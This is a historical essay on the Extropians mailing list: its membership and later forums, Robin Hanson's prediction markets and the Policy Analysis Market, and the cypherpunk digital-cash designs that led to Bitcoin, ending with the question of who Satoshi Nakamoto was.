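Participants knew about the gender imbalance and repeatedly discussed it. In a February 1998 thread called *Where are the Women?*, one man complained that there were "very few extropian women" and suggested cloning some. Three years later, E. Shaun Russell posted figures for the institute's paid membership. In *re: anybody out there?*, Amara Graps (2001) replied that the percentage of women seemed too low for Extropians in general and guessed 20 to 30%. She had seen more women in the discussions than eight or ten years earlier, and said about a third of the people at the three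 conferences she attended were women. She warned that her impression could be badly biased because she had not followed the list steadily. Chris Rasch (2001), in the same thread, suspected that many of the women at conferences had only come along with their partners.

Graps's estimate deserves some weight because she had been around for a long time, but the 2002 poll, in which more than 80% of respondents were men, is better evidence. Women were probably well under a quarter of the people posting.

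One participant tried to explain why few women posted, arguing in *Re: Meow* (1996) that Extropians tended to be technology enthusiasts and that few women worked in engineering and the physical sciences. This must be part of the reason. Kathryn Aegis described another in *Re: Where are the Women?* (1998). When she became the first woman to post to a separate Transhumanist list, at least fifteen men told her that they didn't want girls there, and two of them asked the list's owner to remove her. She also said that many of her Extropian friends were men. But hostility of this kind would put women off joining either list, however many female engineers there were.

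The evidence on countries is less complete. Most of the movement's activity was in the United States. In 1998 the institute ran regional lists for Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, the East Coast, Canada and Europe. One of the 13 personal addresses in the 1994 statistics is British. Later participants included Sandberg in Sweden, Graps at a Max Planck institute in Germany, and Broderick from Australia.

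By August 2000, the list had clearly spread well beyond California. In *Extropians By Subject*, the index for that month, several replies start with "SV:" or "R:", the Scandinavian and Italian versions of "Re:". The same month's messages include an announcement of an Irish transhumanist group. This evidence doesn't show what percentage of posters lived elsewhere, and an address ending in ".com" could belong to someone anywhere.

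Nobody seems to have surveyed occupations. In 1994, four of the 13 personal addresses belonged to universities, but universities were one of the main places where people had email. The regulars include programmers and scientists, but also a novelist, an artist and a lawyer, Greg Burch, who gave the banquet speech at the fifth conference. People with public careers are the easiest to identify, so any count based on them would exaggerate how distinguished the list was. For example, the index does not give the real name of Spudboy100, who wrote more than anyone else in the 1999 sample.

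### Where the regulars still talk

The list still exists as extropy-chat. Prisco says its official archive begins in October 2003, at most about six months after the old list's archive ends. When Kane added the newer archive, the total rose to 256,000 messages, so extropy-chat has produced nearly as many messages as the old list, but over a much longer time.

Tymes told Kane that most of the old list's busiest posters would turn up on the new one. He admitted that the conversation had changed, partly because some of the predictions had started to come true. Self-improving AI had once been purely hypothetical, he wrote, but now there were at least technical examples of it. Politics had also become a bigger worry.

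Some of the old regulars also use *extropolis*, a Google group that Clark calls his "new list". It is named after the floating city in Tom Bell's magazine article. The group allows political campaigning and personal attacks, so one of its founders compared it to a rough country-western bar next door to extropy-chat, the nice restaurant.

By 8 January 2026, Extropolis had 1,971 conversations. Clark had started 23 of the latest 30, on subjects such as computer chips, cancer vaccines and Donald Trump, and 21 of those had no reply. By this measure, the group depends much more on one person than the old list did in 1999, when the busiest sender wrote 15% of the messages.

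Other people still post there. Keith Henson, who wrote for the magazine's second issue and sat on a panel at the first conference, posted in December 2025 about having known Drexler since 1975. He was replying to a message from extropy-chat, so that list was still in use too. Prisco wished the group a merry Christmas and expressed high hopes for space and AI in 2026. On 7 January Vita-More advertised an online discussion, "AI and Human", for 9 January with herself, More, Sandberg and Yudkowsky. All four had posted to the old list in 1999.

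## Robin Hanson, the economists and idea futures, 1990 to 2003

When Robin Hanson joined the list in 1991, he was an AI researcher with two degrees in physics, one in the philosophy of science and none in economics. He was already promoting the idea he is best known for, a market where people bet on disputed claims and the price serves as a probability. He called it idea futures, but most people now say prediction markets. He organised the list's 1998 debate on the singularity and later became an economics professor.

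### From physics to economics

According to Hanson's CV, *Robin D. Hanson*, he worked on machine learning at Lockheed from 1984 to 1989 and on Bayesian statistics, the mathematics of updating beliefs on evidence, at NASA until 1993. In Ars Electronica's *Idea Futures*, which he wrote in 1995 with two programmers, Mark James and Sean Morgan, he recounts leaving graduate school in 1984 to join a circle of technologists who were planning Xanadu, a publishing system in which readers could easily find every criticism of a document. In 1988, just as Xanadu was getting funding, he began to doubt the plan and looked for another way to improve public argument. He settled on betting markets on science and technology. He and his friends expected the bets to favour their own views over those of academic critics and "clueless pundits".

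Hanson wrote up idea futures as *Could Gambling Save Science* (Hanson, 1990) for a London conference on gambling, while he was a visiting researcher at the Foresight Institute. The mailing list didn't exist yet, so he can't have got the idea from it.

The version for *Extropy* appeared in the winter of 1992. *Idea Futures* ended with an appeal for help. Hanson thought the only people likely to build such a market were those unhappy with how experts treated subjects like cryonics, "people perhaps like Extropy readers". He had himself failed to sell a board game based on the idea, and had spent so long on the internal features of an email version that he never got it going.

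In 1993 Hanson went to Caltech for a doctorate in social science, because he felt nobody with power would listen to him without credentials. George Mason University's *Robin D Hanson* dates the doctorate to 1997, while his CV gives 1998. After two years in health policy at Berkeley, he joined George Mason as an assistant professor of economics in August 1999. Truthdig's *What Are the Chances* (2026), a critical history of prediction markets, credits his work on those markets for the job. That work may have helped, but his dissertation was on other subjects (product bans, voters, social insurance and persistent disagreement), and the university lists his fields as health policy, regulation and formal political theory.

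Hanson also wrote a 1994 essay for the magazine, listed in *Robin Hanson's Non-Academic Publications With Abstracts*. He argued that if people learned to copy human minds into computers before they could build human-level AI, the copies would multiply quickly and wages would fall, but total wealth would rise.

Hanson never called himself an Extropian. On his home page, *Robin D. Hanson*, he recommended the list, especially Hal Finney's posts, but wrote that he didn't sign onto any "ism". In April 2000 someone posted a magazine article that described Extropians as wealthy people who spent massive sums on anti-ageing research. Hanson's entire reply, in *Re: Another Post-humaninty Critique* (2000), was "If only it were true."

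### How a bet becomes a probability

Idea futures starts with a claim precise enough to settle, such as "a person will land on Mars by 2020", along with a named judge and a judging date. A bank sells a trader a pair of coupons for $1. One pays $1 if the claim is true, and the other pays $1 if it is false. Exactly one will pay, so the bank risks nothing.

People then trade the coupons. If the "true" coupon costs 23 cents, people who think the chance is above 23% expect to profit by buying it, which pushes the price up, while people who think the chance is lower sell. Hanson therefore read a price of 23 cents as a consensus that the chance was about 23%. This is approximate, because prices also depend on how much money each side has and how much risk people will accept. He listed the risk problem among nearly fifty objections and referred readers to his longer papers for replies.

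Related prices also need to stay consistent. If the two coupons together cost 95 cents, a trader can buy both, return the pair to the bank for $1 and keep the 5 cents. Traders seeking such profits push the combined price back towards $1.

Some claims take decades to settle, and few people would leave money idle for that long. Hanson's coupons could therefore pay out in shares or interest-bearing bonds instead of plain dollars.

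Judging was a harder problem, because a proper investigation could cost more than the bets were worth. Suppose it costs $10,000, but traders hold only $5,000 in coupons and have agreed to spend at most 10% of that on judging. Under Hanson's "audit lottery", the bank would gamble the $5,000 at fair odds for a 1 in 20 chance of turning it into $100,000. If it won, 10% of that would pay for the investigation. If it lost, the coupons would become worthless and nobody would need to judge the bets. The average payoff stays the same apart from the fee, but few people seem likely to accept a system that made their correct bets worthless 19 times out of 20.

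Hanson illustrated the idea with a fictional struggling physics student, Pat Thgisni, whose surname is "insight" backwards. Pat has a correct idea about detecting neutrinos, but the professors won't check his calculations, so he opens a market on it at 30%. His university quietly bets against him to avoid embarrassment, and the price falls to 2%. The extra money attracts speculators, who hire students to redo the calculations. Pat eventually makes $700,000 on a $20,000 investment.

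Hanson meant the story to promote idea futures, but it also shows a drawback. A few years before experiments confirm Pat's idea, a professor's mistaken paper drives the price down to 1%. A funding agency that trusted the market at that point would have dropped the project.

The main practical obstacle was gambling law. Britain was the only country Hanson knew of that allowed such bets, and bookmakers there preferred subjects like UFOs and Yetis to disputed physics. Bell, the magazine's co-founder, later wrote a law article on markets in science claims. He found the policies behind American gambling and commodities law more favorable to such markets than the laws themselves.

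### The Calgary game

David McFadzean, who later administered the list, showed the *Extropy* article to friends in 1994. They met every week in the graduate students' bar at the University of Calgary to talk about subjects like neural networks and artificial life. The group first thought of playing the game on paper, then decided to put it on the World Wide Web.

Morgan and James wrote the software at their employer, the Alberta Research Council, although it was not an official project. Morgan told Hanson about it on 31 July. Hanson was delighted and sent them his old code and plenty of advice. Morgan and James had a first version by 15 August, and the group announced a public test on the Extropians list on 23 September.

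McFadzean, Ken Kittlitz and Duane Hewitt presented the game at the second Extro conference in June 1995, but according to the 1995 account, Morgan and James did the programming. McFadzean ran the mailing lists where players worked on the wording of claims. Midas Oracle's *HISTORY*, a timeline of prediction markets, names all five as founders, along with a Greg James.

This is a fairly clear case of the Extropian network turning an idea into a working game. McFadzean and Kittlitz subscribed to the magazine and belonged to the list, Morgan read the list without posting, and some of the game's first players came from the list. But the magazine article mattered more than any discussion on the list, and the people who acted on the article were friends who already met in person.

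The game had about 30 users within a month, more than 600 by April 1995 and about 1,200 by July. Each player received $50 a week in play money, according to the Los Angeles Daily News (1995). The allowance weakened the incentive the idea relied on. Hanson later told Science News that people who know nothing "will lose on average" and leave the market, but players with a weekly allowance could keep making bad bets indefinitely.

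Four of the prices from July 1995 survive in that newspaper's report and in Johnson's *A real marketplace of ideas*:

| Claim | Price | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Quebec votes to separate from Canada | 9% | Voters narrowly said no that October |
| Someone proves cold fusion | 15% | Nobody has |
| Scientists discover an AIDS vaccine by 2000 | 30% | They did not |
| Colin Powell runs for president | 21% | He did not run |

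All four claims failed. If the prices were right and the claims were unrelated, the chance of that was about 43%, so the result is unsurprising. Four claims are far too few to show whether the players were good forecasters. The 9% price for the Quebec claim looks low in hindsight because the vote was so close.

The game won a Golden Nica, the top award of the Ars Electronica festival in Austria, in 1995. It became the Foresight Exchange in autumn 1996, according to the Times of India (1998). The newspaper also reported that the research council agreed to fund the project in 1993, but that can't be right because the Calgary group only took up the idea in 1994. The Foresight Institute ran idea futures markets at its 1999 and 2000 meetings. Hanson, Kittlitz and Chris Hibbert helped people use the software at the 2000 meeting, according to the Foresight Institute's *Idea Futures Activity at the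 2000 Senior Associates Gathering* (2000).

### A market that works with one trader

Traders in a market on an obscure question may have nobody to trade with. Hanson's solution was a market maker, a program that always offers to buy or sell and changes its price after each trade. He included one in the appendix to his 1992 article. For a yes/no claim, its prices followed the same S-shaped curve as the logarithmic market scoring rule, the later version for which he became known among researchers. He circulated the rule as a working paper in 2002 and published it as *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007).

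A scoring rule pays a forecaster according to the probability they gave to what actually happened. Hanson's version lets anyone replace the current forecast with their own. They receive the score for their new forecast and pay the score for the old one, so their result is:

b × ln(new probability of the actual outcome ÷ old probability of that outcome)

Here ln is the natural logarithm and b is a number the sponsor chooses. With a larger b, traders can win or lose more by moving the price, and the sponsor can lose more too.

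Suppose b is $100 and a yes/no question starts at a price of 0.5. Ann moves the price to 0.7. If the answer is yes, she gains $100 × ln(0.7 ÷ 0.5), or about $33.6. If it is no, she loses about $51.1, because she cut the probability of "no" from 0.5 to 0.3. Bob then moves the price from 0.7 to 0.9.

| | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Ann, 0.5 to 0.7 | +33.65 | −51.08 |
| Bob, 0.7 to 0.9 | +25.13 | −109.86 |
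| Sponsor | −58.78 | +160.94 |

Ann's move is a good bet only if she thinks the chance of "yes" is above about 60%. If she believes it is 70%, her average profit is about $8.20, and she would expect less from stopping at any other price. So she does best by reporting what she thinks, provided she cares only about her average winnings. She doesn't need Bob or anyone else to take the other side.

The sponsor pays for this convenience, but only up to a limit. When Bob replaces Ann's forecast, his payment for her old score cancels what the sponsor owes her for it, so the sponsor's loss depends only on the starting and final prices. The sponsor loses the most when traders push the price all the way to the right answer, which costs 100 × ln 2, or about $69.30, however many people trade.

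The rule also handles combinations of events. Rain or no rain on three separate days gives eight possible combinations, and a market on all eight can cost the sponsor at most 100 × ln 8, or about $208, the same as three separate markets. A trader can also bet that it will rain on Tuesday if it rains on Monday without changing the estimate for Monday. Hanson proved that, with three or more possible outcomes, only the logarithmic rule has this property. When there are many events, however, computing every new price can become impractical.

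### The Policy Analysis Market

The US Defense Department paid for the most ambitious test of these ideas. In *The Policy Analysis Market (and FutureMAP) Archive*, Hanson recalls that Michael Foster, who ran a quantum computing programme at the National Science Foundation, persuaded the department's research agency, DARPA, to fund prediction markets from 2001. Net Exchange was one of the two firms that won contracts. Its founder, John Ledyard, had been one of Hanson's doctoral advisers at Caltech, and Hanson joined the project as a subcontractor from George Mason. His academic contacts probably helped him more here than his Extropian ones.

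The team planned to cover eight countries in the Middle East. Traders would bet on each country's economy, political stability and military activity, and on American involvement there. They could also bet on combinations, such as how withdrawing US troops from Saudi Arabia would affect stability in neighbouring countries. The Economist Intelligence Unit would judge the results. The team had wanted to cover the whole world, but the judges' fees were too high.

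The first trial went badly. A dozen students made only about a dozen trades over a few days. The team then compared three trading systems in the laboratory, where groups of six people set 255 prices in five minutes, and Hanson's market maker was the most accurate. Polk, Hanson and colleagues announced in *The Policy Analysis Market* (2003) that the market would open with this market maker as its only trading system.

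On 28 July 2003 two Democratic senators, Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan, attacked the project at a press conference. Dorgan (2003), in *DARPA and the Futures Market*, told the Senate that it was "unbelievably stupid" to think a betting system could replace real intelligence. He cited possible bets on the assassination of Yasser Arafat, the overthrow of the King of Jordan and a biological attack on Israel. The next morning Senator John Warner announced that the Pentagon had agreed to stop the project, as Mark (2003) reported in *Pentagon Folds Hand in Online Terrorism Futures Scheme*. John Poindexter, who headed the office that ran it and was already notorious for his part in the Iran-Contra scandal of the 1980s, resigned within days.

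Hanson calls the accusation that people would bet on individual terrorist attacks false, and complains that nobody in Congress asked the team whether it was true. He is right that such bets were not the main purpose, and the senators exaggerated, but their examples came from DARPA and the team. The project's website showed Arafat's assassination and a North Korean missile attack as sample items, and Polk and colleagues had planned a contract on deaths from terrorism. DARPA had also told Congress in May that the programme could help predict a biological attack on Israel.

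There was much less reason to fear that someone would commit murder to win a bet. The team had only $50,000 to subsidise trading, so it had limited each bet to a few tens of dollars. The first hundred testers, due to start on 1 September, would have received $100 each.

Hanson later analysed 396 media articles about the affair in a draft titled "The Informed Press Favored the Policy Analysis Market", which is quoted on the web page *terrorism futures*. The title states his conclusion, but he was hardly a neutral judge. The market never opened to the public, so nobody knows whether it would have predicted anything useful.

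The idea survived the scandal, and Truthdig reports that Shayne Coplan came across Hanson's work in 2019 and launched the betting site Polymarket the following year. By April 2026 Polymarket and its rival Kalshi were together handling nearly $24 billion a month. Bets on these sites can be far larger than the Pentagon project allowed, and one anonymous bettor collected $554,000 after a US-Israeli strike killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. In 1995 Jim Bell (no relation to the magazine's co-founder) proposed "Assassination Politics", a scheme to reward people who correctly "predicted" officials' deaths. Hanson had presented his idea five years earlier, although Truthdig describes it as a more respectable form of Bell's.

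### Were there other economists?

Hanson is the only professional economist found so far among the regular posters or the magazine's writers, although another could have left before the public archive starts in 1996. He is also the only economist among the prominent members named in *a double feature on the extropians*.

Two people who could be called economists spoke at the conferences. Michael Rothschild, whose book *Bionomics* compares an economy to an ecosystem, gave a talk in 1995. Hal Varian, a well-known academic economist, joined a panel on business in 2001 and discussed one of Hanson's papers in the *New York Times* in May 2003. Both count as associates.

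The economists whom Extropians talked about most were not on the mailing list. Fred, an early member writing in *Call To Libertarians*, remembered several of the first participants in Silicon Valley reading Friedrich Hayek's *The Fatal Conceit*, a case against central planning. Hayek was in his nineties when the list began and died in 1992. The magazine later put his portrait on a mock banknote worth "Fifteen Hayeks", according to *Digital Cash*. The Extropians' reading list included David Friedman, and in *Re: Crypto & Taxes*, May (1995) quoted a poster who recommended Friedman's book to the cypherpunks because it argued from efficiency instead of morals.

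Much of this interest was political. In *Re: Transhuman List Blatant Commentary*, Bradbury (1999) quoted a participant who had joined when the list had "an explicit anarcho-capitalist bias" and thought it had since softened. Such participants wanted arguments for free markets, not necessarily tests of how a particular market behaves.

Prediction markets gained support among leading economists through universities. "The Promise of Prediction Markets", published in *Science* in 2008, called for the US government to remove legal barriers to them. Hanson, Varian, Ledyard and Forsythe were among those who signed it, along with the Nobel laureates Kenneth Arrow and Thomas Schelling.

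Hanson enjoyed long conversations at George Mason with the economists Bryan Caplan and Tyler Cowen. But he wrote on his home page that his colleagues lacked the "can-do engineering spirit and gee-whiz techie gossip" he missed from his technologist friends.

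## The cryptographers and digital money, 1992 to 2009

Hanson's betting markets needed a bank to sell the coupons and pay the winners. Several other Extropians wanted money that worked without a bank, or at least with a bank that couldn't see whom its customers were paying. Some of them were also cypherpunks and usually shared their designs with that group first.

### Who belonged to both lists

Tim May wrote "The Crypto Anarchist Manifesto" in an hour and a half in September 1988, according to Reason. He predicted that cryptography would change companies and government interference in business as deeply as printing had changed the medieval guilds. In 1992 he and Eric Hughes called the first cypherpunk meetings. May recalled in 1999 that Hugh Daniel arranged the mailing list and John Gilmore hosted it on his own machine. The list was running by 25 September 1992, when Hughes called it "recently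 formed" on Usenet, a network of public discussion groups. The Extropians list was then about a year old.

The two groups mixed almost at once. That November some Extropians asked about the new cypherpunks list, so May (1992) sent them a description. He then forwarded it to the cypherpunks with an apology to "those who are getting this twice". So within about two months of the cypherpunks list's launch, he knew, or at least assumed, that some people were on both lists.

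The party invitation that Whitaker sent to both lists in April 1994 supports the same conclusion. He welcomed "Extropians, cypherpunks, and other fellow travellers", whether or not they were going to the conference. He posted it only about twelve hours before the party, so he evidently expected both lists to reach people within driving distance of Cupertino. The invitation is good evidence that the groups socialised, but it doesn't show how many people subscribed to both lists. Jon Evans (2022), in *Extropia's Children, Chapter 3*, writes that "many" 1990s cypherpunks were also Extropians, which is plausible but imprecise.

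Perry Metzger started the Extropians list before the cypherpunks existed. Wei Dai joined the cypherpunks about three years before he joined the Extropians. The order is uncertain for the other three. May could have joined the Extropians at any time between 1991 and November 1992. Hal Finney was posting to the cypherpunks by December 1993. He was probably on the Extropians list well before its public archive starts in 1996, because he later remembered its lost early discussions fondly in a comment that Turing Church quotes. Nick Szabo was active in both circles, but it is unclear when he joined either list.

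May and Metzger had both left the Extropians list by early 1994. More's undated story of Metzger going "cold turkey" must therefore take place by then, unless Metzger came back for a while. May could have seen Whitaker's invitation only through the cypherpunks or a friend, since he was no longer on the list.

### Chaum's electronic cash

Finney was a game developer who had also worked on PGP, a free program for encrypting email. In early 1993 he wrote a seven-page article for the magazine, *Protecting Privacy with Electronic Cash*, about the cryptographer David Chaum's design for electronic cash. Finney worried that every card payment and phone call left a record in some company's database. He thought privacy laws would not help much, because governments enforced them badly and exempted themselves.

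Chaum's alternative relied on public-key cryptography, in which each user has a secret key and a matching public one. A bank can sign a message with its secret key, and anyone can use the public key to check the signature. A payment then takes four steps:

1. Alice asks her bank for a $1 note. The bank takes $1 from her account and signs a message that works as the note.
2. Alice uses a mathematical trick to give the note a serial number that the bank has not seen.
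3. She emails the note to Bob, who checks the bank's signature.
4. Bob sends it to the bank, which looks up the serial number. If nobody has deposited that number before, the bank pays Bob $1.

The bank knows that Alice withdrew a dollar and that Bob deposited one, but it can't connect the two. Finney also described remailers, computers that strip the sender's name from an email and pass it on, because an ordinary email from Alice to Bob would reveal the payment.

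Finney thought the trick in the second step was too complex for the article. In the basic version, the bank publishes two numbers, *n* and *e*, and keeps a third, *d*, secret. It signs a number by raising it to the power *d* and keeping only the remainder after dividing by *n*. Raising the signature to the power *e* and taking the remainder again gives back the original number. Before Alice sends the bank her serial number, she multiplies it by *r*^*e*, where *r* is a random number that only she knows. The signature comes back multiplied by *r*, so she divides by *r* to get a valid signature on her real serial number.

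The method works even with tiny numbers. Let *n* be 33, *e* be 3 and *d* be 7. Alice wants a signature on serial number 5 and picks *r* = 2. She calculates 5 × 2³ = 40, divides it by 33 and sends the bank the remainder, 7. The bank signs 7 and returns 28. She divides by 2 and gets 14. Bob can check that 14³ = 2,744 leaves a remainder of 5 when he divides it by 33. The bank has seen only 7 and 28, so it doesn't recognise 5 or 14 when Bob deposits them. Real keys have hundreds of digits, because anyone could work out the secret number *d* if *n* were as small as 33.

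In a message to the cypherpunks that December, Finney explained that a bank could use a different exponent for each denomination to set a note's value without seeing what it was signing.

This protects Alice's privacy, but it leaves the bank in charge. Anyone can copy an electronic note, and only the bank's list of used serial numbers stops them from spending it twice. Finney admitted that checking every payment with the bank could be inconvenient. The notes also become worthless if the bank closes. Chaum had founded a company in Amsterdam, DigiCash, to run such a system, and Szabo had gone to work there, according to *Digital Cash*. DigiCash went bankrupt in 1998, and its currency failed too.

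### Szabo's smart contracts

Szabo wanted software to enforce agreements as well as make payments. He called such programs "smart contracts", a term he coined in 1994 according to an online profile, *Nick Szabo*. In his best-known example, which he repeated at the fifth Extro conference, a buyer gets a car on credit and the key works only while the monthly payments are up to date, so the lender doesn't need to sue or send someone to collect the car.

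Anders Sandberg, a regular on the list, told Turing Church that participants discussed smart contracts as a way to implement the privately produced law that Bell had written about. Smart contracts would have suited the Extropians well, since people could use them to make enforceable agreements without a state's courts.

But the car's software needs a way to check whether the buyer has paid. If it relies on a bank for this, the bank can lock the buyer out by mistake or on a government's orders. The software also needs a reliable record of who owns the car. Prisco likes smart contracts for simple bets on football matches, where the program can get the result from news reports, but he doesn't want software to make decisions that call for judgement.

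### Dai's b-money

The next designs replaced the bank's promise to pay with proof that a computer had done some work. The British cypherpunk Adam Back had invented a system for producing such proof, Hashcash, in March 1997 to deter spam by making each email take computing work to send. It uses a hash function, which turns any text into a scrambled number of fixed length. The sender keeps changing a small part of the text until the result starts with enough zeros. Finding 20 zeros in binary takes about a million tries on average, and each extra zero doubles the work, but the recipient can check the answer in one step.

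Wei Dai proposed using such puzzles to create money. He had studied computer science at the University of Washington and wrote Crypto++, a library of encryption software, according to the profile *Wei Dai*. On his home page, Dai describes b-money as a way for a group of "untraceable digital pseudonyms" to pay each other and enforce contracts without outside help.

In the first version, every user keeps a copy of the ledger, which lists how much money each pseudonym owns. Someone who solves a puzzle announces the answer, and everyone credits them with new money. To pay Bob, Alice announces a signed payment, and everyone moves the money from her account to his. No one can change the ledger alone, because everyone else has a copy.

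In b-money, Alice could have $10 and announce two $10 payments at the same moment, one to Bob and one to Carol. People who heard about Bob's payment first would reject Carol's, and the others would do the opposite. This would leave two conflicting ledgers, and b-money has no practical rule for choosing between them. Dai avoided the problem by assuming a synchronous broadcast channel that nobody could jam. Bitcoin Wiki's *B-money* calls this first version impractical for that reason. In his second version, a group of servers tracks the balances, which is more realistic but requires trusting the servers.

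Dai announced b-money on the cypherpunks list in November 1998, although he was by then on the Extropians list and a timeline of his writings has him leaving the cypherpunks in 1996. Either the timeline is incomplete or he went back to reach the people most likely to understand the proposal.

Nobody built b-money, but Back took a close interest in it. On 6 December he suggested using Hashcash to create the money, with puzzles that got harder over time so that faster computers wouldn't cause inflation. The following April he proposed a public timestamp for every transaction, to be published as a short digital fingerprint in the classified advertisements of the *New York Times*. Carreyrou and Freedman (2026), in *My quest to solve bitcoin's great mystery*, found these messages while looking for Bitcoin's inventor.

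### Szabo's bit gold

Szabo made his own proposal, bit gold, in 1998. He shared it on a different list, Libtech, according to a later history also called *Bit Gold*. The fullest surviving description must have been written or revised later, because it mentions software Finney released in 2004.

Szabo wanted a digital object that was as hard to make as gold but could travel over the internet. In *Bit Gold*, Alice's computer starts from a public string of digits and produces a new one by solving a puzzle that requires a lot of computation. Several independent services timestamp the new string. Alice then adds it to a public register of owners, and the string becomes the starting point for the next puzzle. Anyone can copy the digits, so having them doesn't prove ownership. Alice owns the string because she is the last person in its chain of signed transfers, and a buyer can check the whole chain.

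Bit gold therefore needs no bank to back it or limit the supply, but each string has a different value. A string that took a month to make in 1998 might take an hour on a later computer. Szabo thought dealers could use the timestamps to estimate how hard each string had been to make and combine strings into bundles of equal value, as commodity dealers do. He admitted that someone with a secret, much faster machine could flood the market.

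The register was a bigger problem. Szabo wanted to spread it over many servers so that it didn't depend much on any one of them, and Wikipedia's *Bit Gold proposal* describes his plan for the servers to agree on ownership even if some were dishonest. Such schemes usually work only if most servers are honest, but on an open network one cheat can run a thousand servers and outvote everyone else. *The Bitcoin Annotated* concludes that bit gold never solved the problem of getting people who distrust each other to agree on a single history.

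### Finney builds a working system

Finney was the one who built something. In August 2004 he invited the cypherpunks to try a server for "reusable proofs of work", or RPOW. Finney (2004) explained in *RPOW* that Alice solves a Hashcash puzzle and sends the answer to the server, which gives her a signed token of equal value. She gives the token to Bob, who exchanges it at the server for a new one, and the old one stops working. Tokens can pass through any number of hands this way, but the server issues a new one only in exchange for a solved puzzle or an old token.

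This is close to Chaum's system, except that computing work backs the money instead of dollars. Finney improved on it by letting users check the server. He ran it on a special IBM card that could produce a signed statement of which program it was running. He also published the code, so people could compare it with the statement and confirm that even he could not secretly issue extra tokens.

Finney explained two days later that users still had to trust IBM, because the proof relied on a key the company published. They also depended on one machine. If Finney had to reload the program, every existing token would become worthless, so he advised people not to "go too crazy hoarding" them.

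One reader pointed out that a proof of work that people could store and pass on was just digital cash, so RPOW's purpose was unclear. Finney replied that he knew of no digital cash anyone was running, and that his tokens were "a sort of 'play money'". He planned to let people bet them on online card and dice games. Carreyrou and Freedman found that only a handful of people, including Back, commented on RPOW. *Reusable Proofs of Work*, the project's website, now carries a notice that the project has ended.

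The table gives the earliest known public appearance of each design among these groups, and who was supposed to keep track of the money:

| Design | Where it appeared | Who keeps the record |
|---|---|---|
| Chaum's cash, in Finney's account | *Extropy*, early 1993 | A bank |
| b-money | Cypherpunks, November 1998 | Every user, or a group of servers |
| Bit gold | Libtech, 1998 | A register spread over many servers |
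| RPOW | Cypherpunks, 15 August 2004 | One server that users can check |
| Bitcoin | Cryptography list, 31 October 2008 | Every user, with a rule for settling conflicts |

Only Finney's article came out in an Extropian publication, and it explained a system that Chaum had published years before. B-money, bit gold and RPOW all date from after 1996, so the missing archive does not explain their absence. Their inventors may have picked up or tested ideas on the Extropians list, but they took the finished proposals to more specialised groups.

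### What Bitcoin added

In August 2008 someone using the name Satoshi Nakamoto emailed Back to check a reference to Hashcash. Back pointed out the similarity to b-money, and on 22 August Satoshi wrote to Dai to ask when he had published it, guessing 2006. The exchange survives in *Wei Dai/Satoshi Nakamoto 2009 Bitcoin emails*. Satoshi told Dai that the new paper "expands on your ideas into a complete working system", and the final version cites b-money.

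That citation doesn't establish that b-money influenced Bitcoin's design, because Satoshi may have first heard of b-money when the paper was nearly finished. Carreyrou and Freedman doubt that Satoshi learned of it so late, since Back's paper on Hashcash, which Satoshi was about to cite, discusses b-money. Satoshi may have been hiding something, or may not have read Back's paper closely. Hashcash's influence is much clearer, since Bitcoin uses the same kind of puzzle. The Bitcoin paper doesn't cite bit gold, although Satoshi described Bitcoin in 2010 as an implementation of both b-money and bit gold.

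Nakamoto, in *Bitcoin*, kept b-money's idea of a ledger that anyone can copy and added a way to settle disagreements:

1. Alice signs a payment and sends it to the network.
2. Computers on the network collect recent payments into a block. Each block also contains a fingerprint of the one before, so the blocks form a chain.
3. The computers compete to solve a puzzle based on their block. The first to succeed sends the block to the others and receives some new bitcoins.
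4. The others check that nobody in the block has spent the same coin twice, then start work on the next one.
5. If two versions of the chain exist, everyone follows the longer one.

Suppose Alice again tries to pay both Bob and Carol with the same coin. The two payments can't appear in the same chain. Some computers may briefly accept the payment to Bob and others the payment to Carol, but before long one chain grows longer than the other, and the payment in the shorter chain no longer counts. Nobody has to find out which payment Alice sent first. Pretending to be a thousand people doesn't help her, because extra names don't give her more computing power to solve the puzzles.

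To reverse an old payment, a cheat would have to redo its block and every later one, then overtake the honest chain. The paper gives the chance of catching up from *z* blocks behind as (*q*/*p*)^*z*, where *q* is the cheat's share of the computing power and *p* is everyone else's. A cheat with 10% of the power who is six blocks behind has a chance of (1/9)⁶, or about 1 in 530,000. With 30%, the chance is about 1 in 160. With half or more, the cheat is certain to catch up eventually. Bitcoin therefore still requires trust that honest users have most of the computing power, and a payment gets harder to undo as blocks are added but never becomes final.

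Bitcoin also addressed Szabo's and Back's worry about faster computers. The software adjusts the difficulty of the puzzles so that a new block takes about ten minutes on average. Faster computers therefore lead to harder puzzles without producing many more coins, and an old coin is worth the same as a new one.

Satoshi announced the paper on the Cryptography list, which Metzger owned and which Carreyrou and Freedman describe as an offshoot of the cypherpunks list. Finney was one of the first to take it seriously. He separated the proposal into "two independent ideas", a shared database without a central operator and a currency like b-money that ran on it. He thought the database was arguably the harder part and that using proof of work to build it was new. His opinion is valuable because he had tried to solve the same problem himself and had needed a central server. The essay *Bitcoin Is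 Worse Is Better* gives more weight to the age of the components, all of which it says had been available for at least eight years. Both views can be right, since nobody before Satoshi had made the components work together.

Satoshi released the software in January 2009, and Finney volunteered to receive the first transfer of bitcoins from one person to another. When Finney praised the code in December 2010, Satoshi replied, "That means a lot coming from you, Hal." By then Bitcoin had drawn on people and ideas from the Extropians' circle for more than two years, though it had started on the mailing list Metzger ran after he left the Extropians.

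### Who Satoshi Nakamoto was

Nobody has proved who Satoshi was, and Finney, Szabo and Dai keep coming up because so few people had designed anything similar. All three denied it, and Szabo told one writer in 2014 that he was "used to it", according to an encyclopaedia entry, *Nick Szabo*. Dai ruled out Szabo partly because Satoshi's private emails credited b-money and didn't mention bit gold. Finney was running a ten-mile race in April 2009 while Satoshi was sending emails, which suggests that they were different people. In April 2026 Carreyrou and Freedman named Back instead in the *New York Times*. They found that he shared 67 of Satoshi's hyphenation errors, against 38 for the next suspect, but they devised this test after they began to suspect him and after a standard comparison of writing styles had failed to separate him from Finney. Back denied it, and Fortune (2026) blamed confirmation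 bias. Two weeks later a film named Finney and the privacy activist Len Sassaman as joint inventors, according to ForkLog's *Documentary names Hal Finney and Len Sassaman as Bitcoin's creators*. Two inventors would explain how Satoshi could send emails during Finney's race, but both men were dead by August 2015, when somebody sent a last message from one of Satoshi's email accounts, so that message would have to be a fake. A signature made with one of Satoshi's original keys would be much stronger evidence than the writing comparisons or the emails. *无人知晓真面目的比特币创始人* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, warned in December that even a signature may not always be reliable evidence, because powerful quantum computers could eventually let other people work out the keys.

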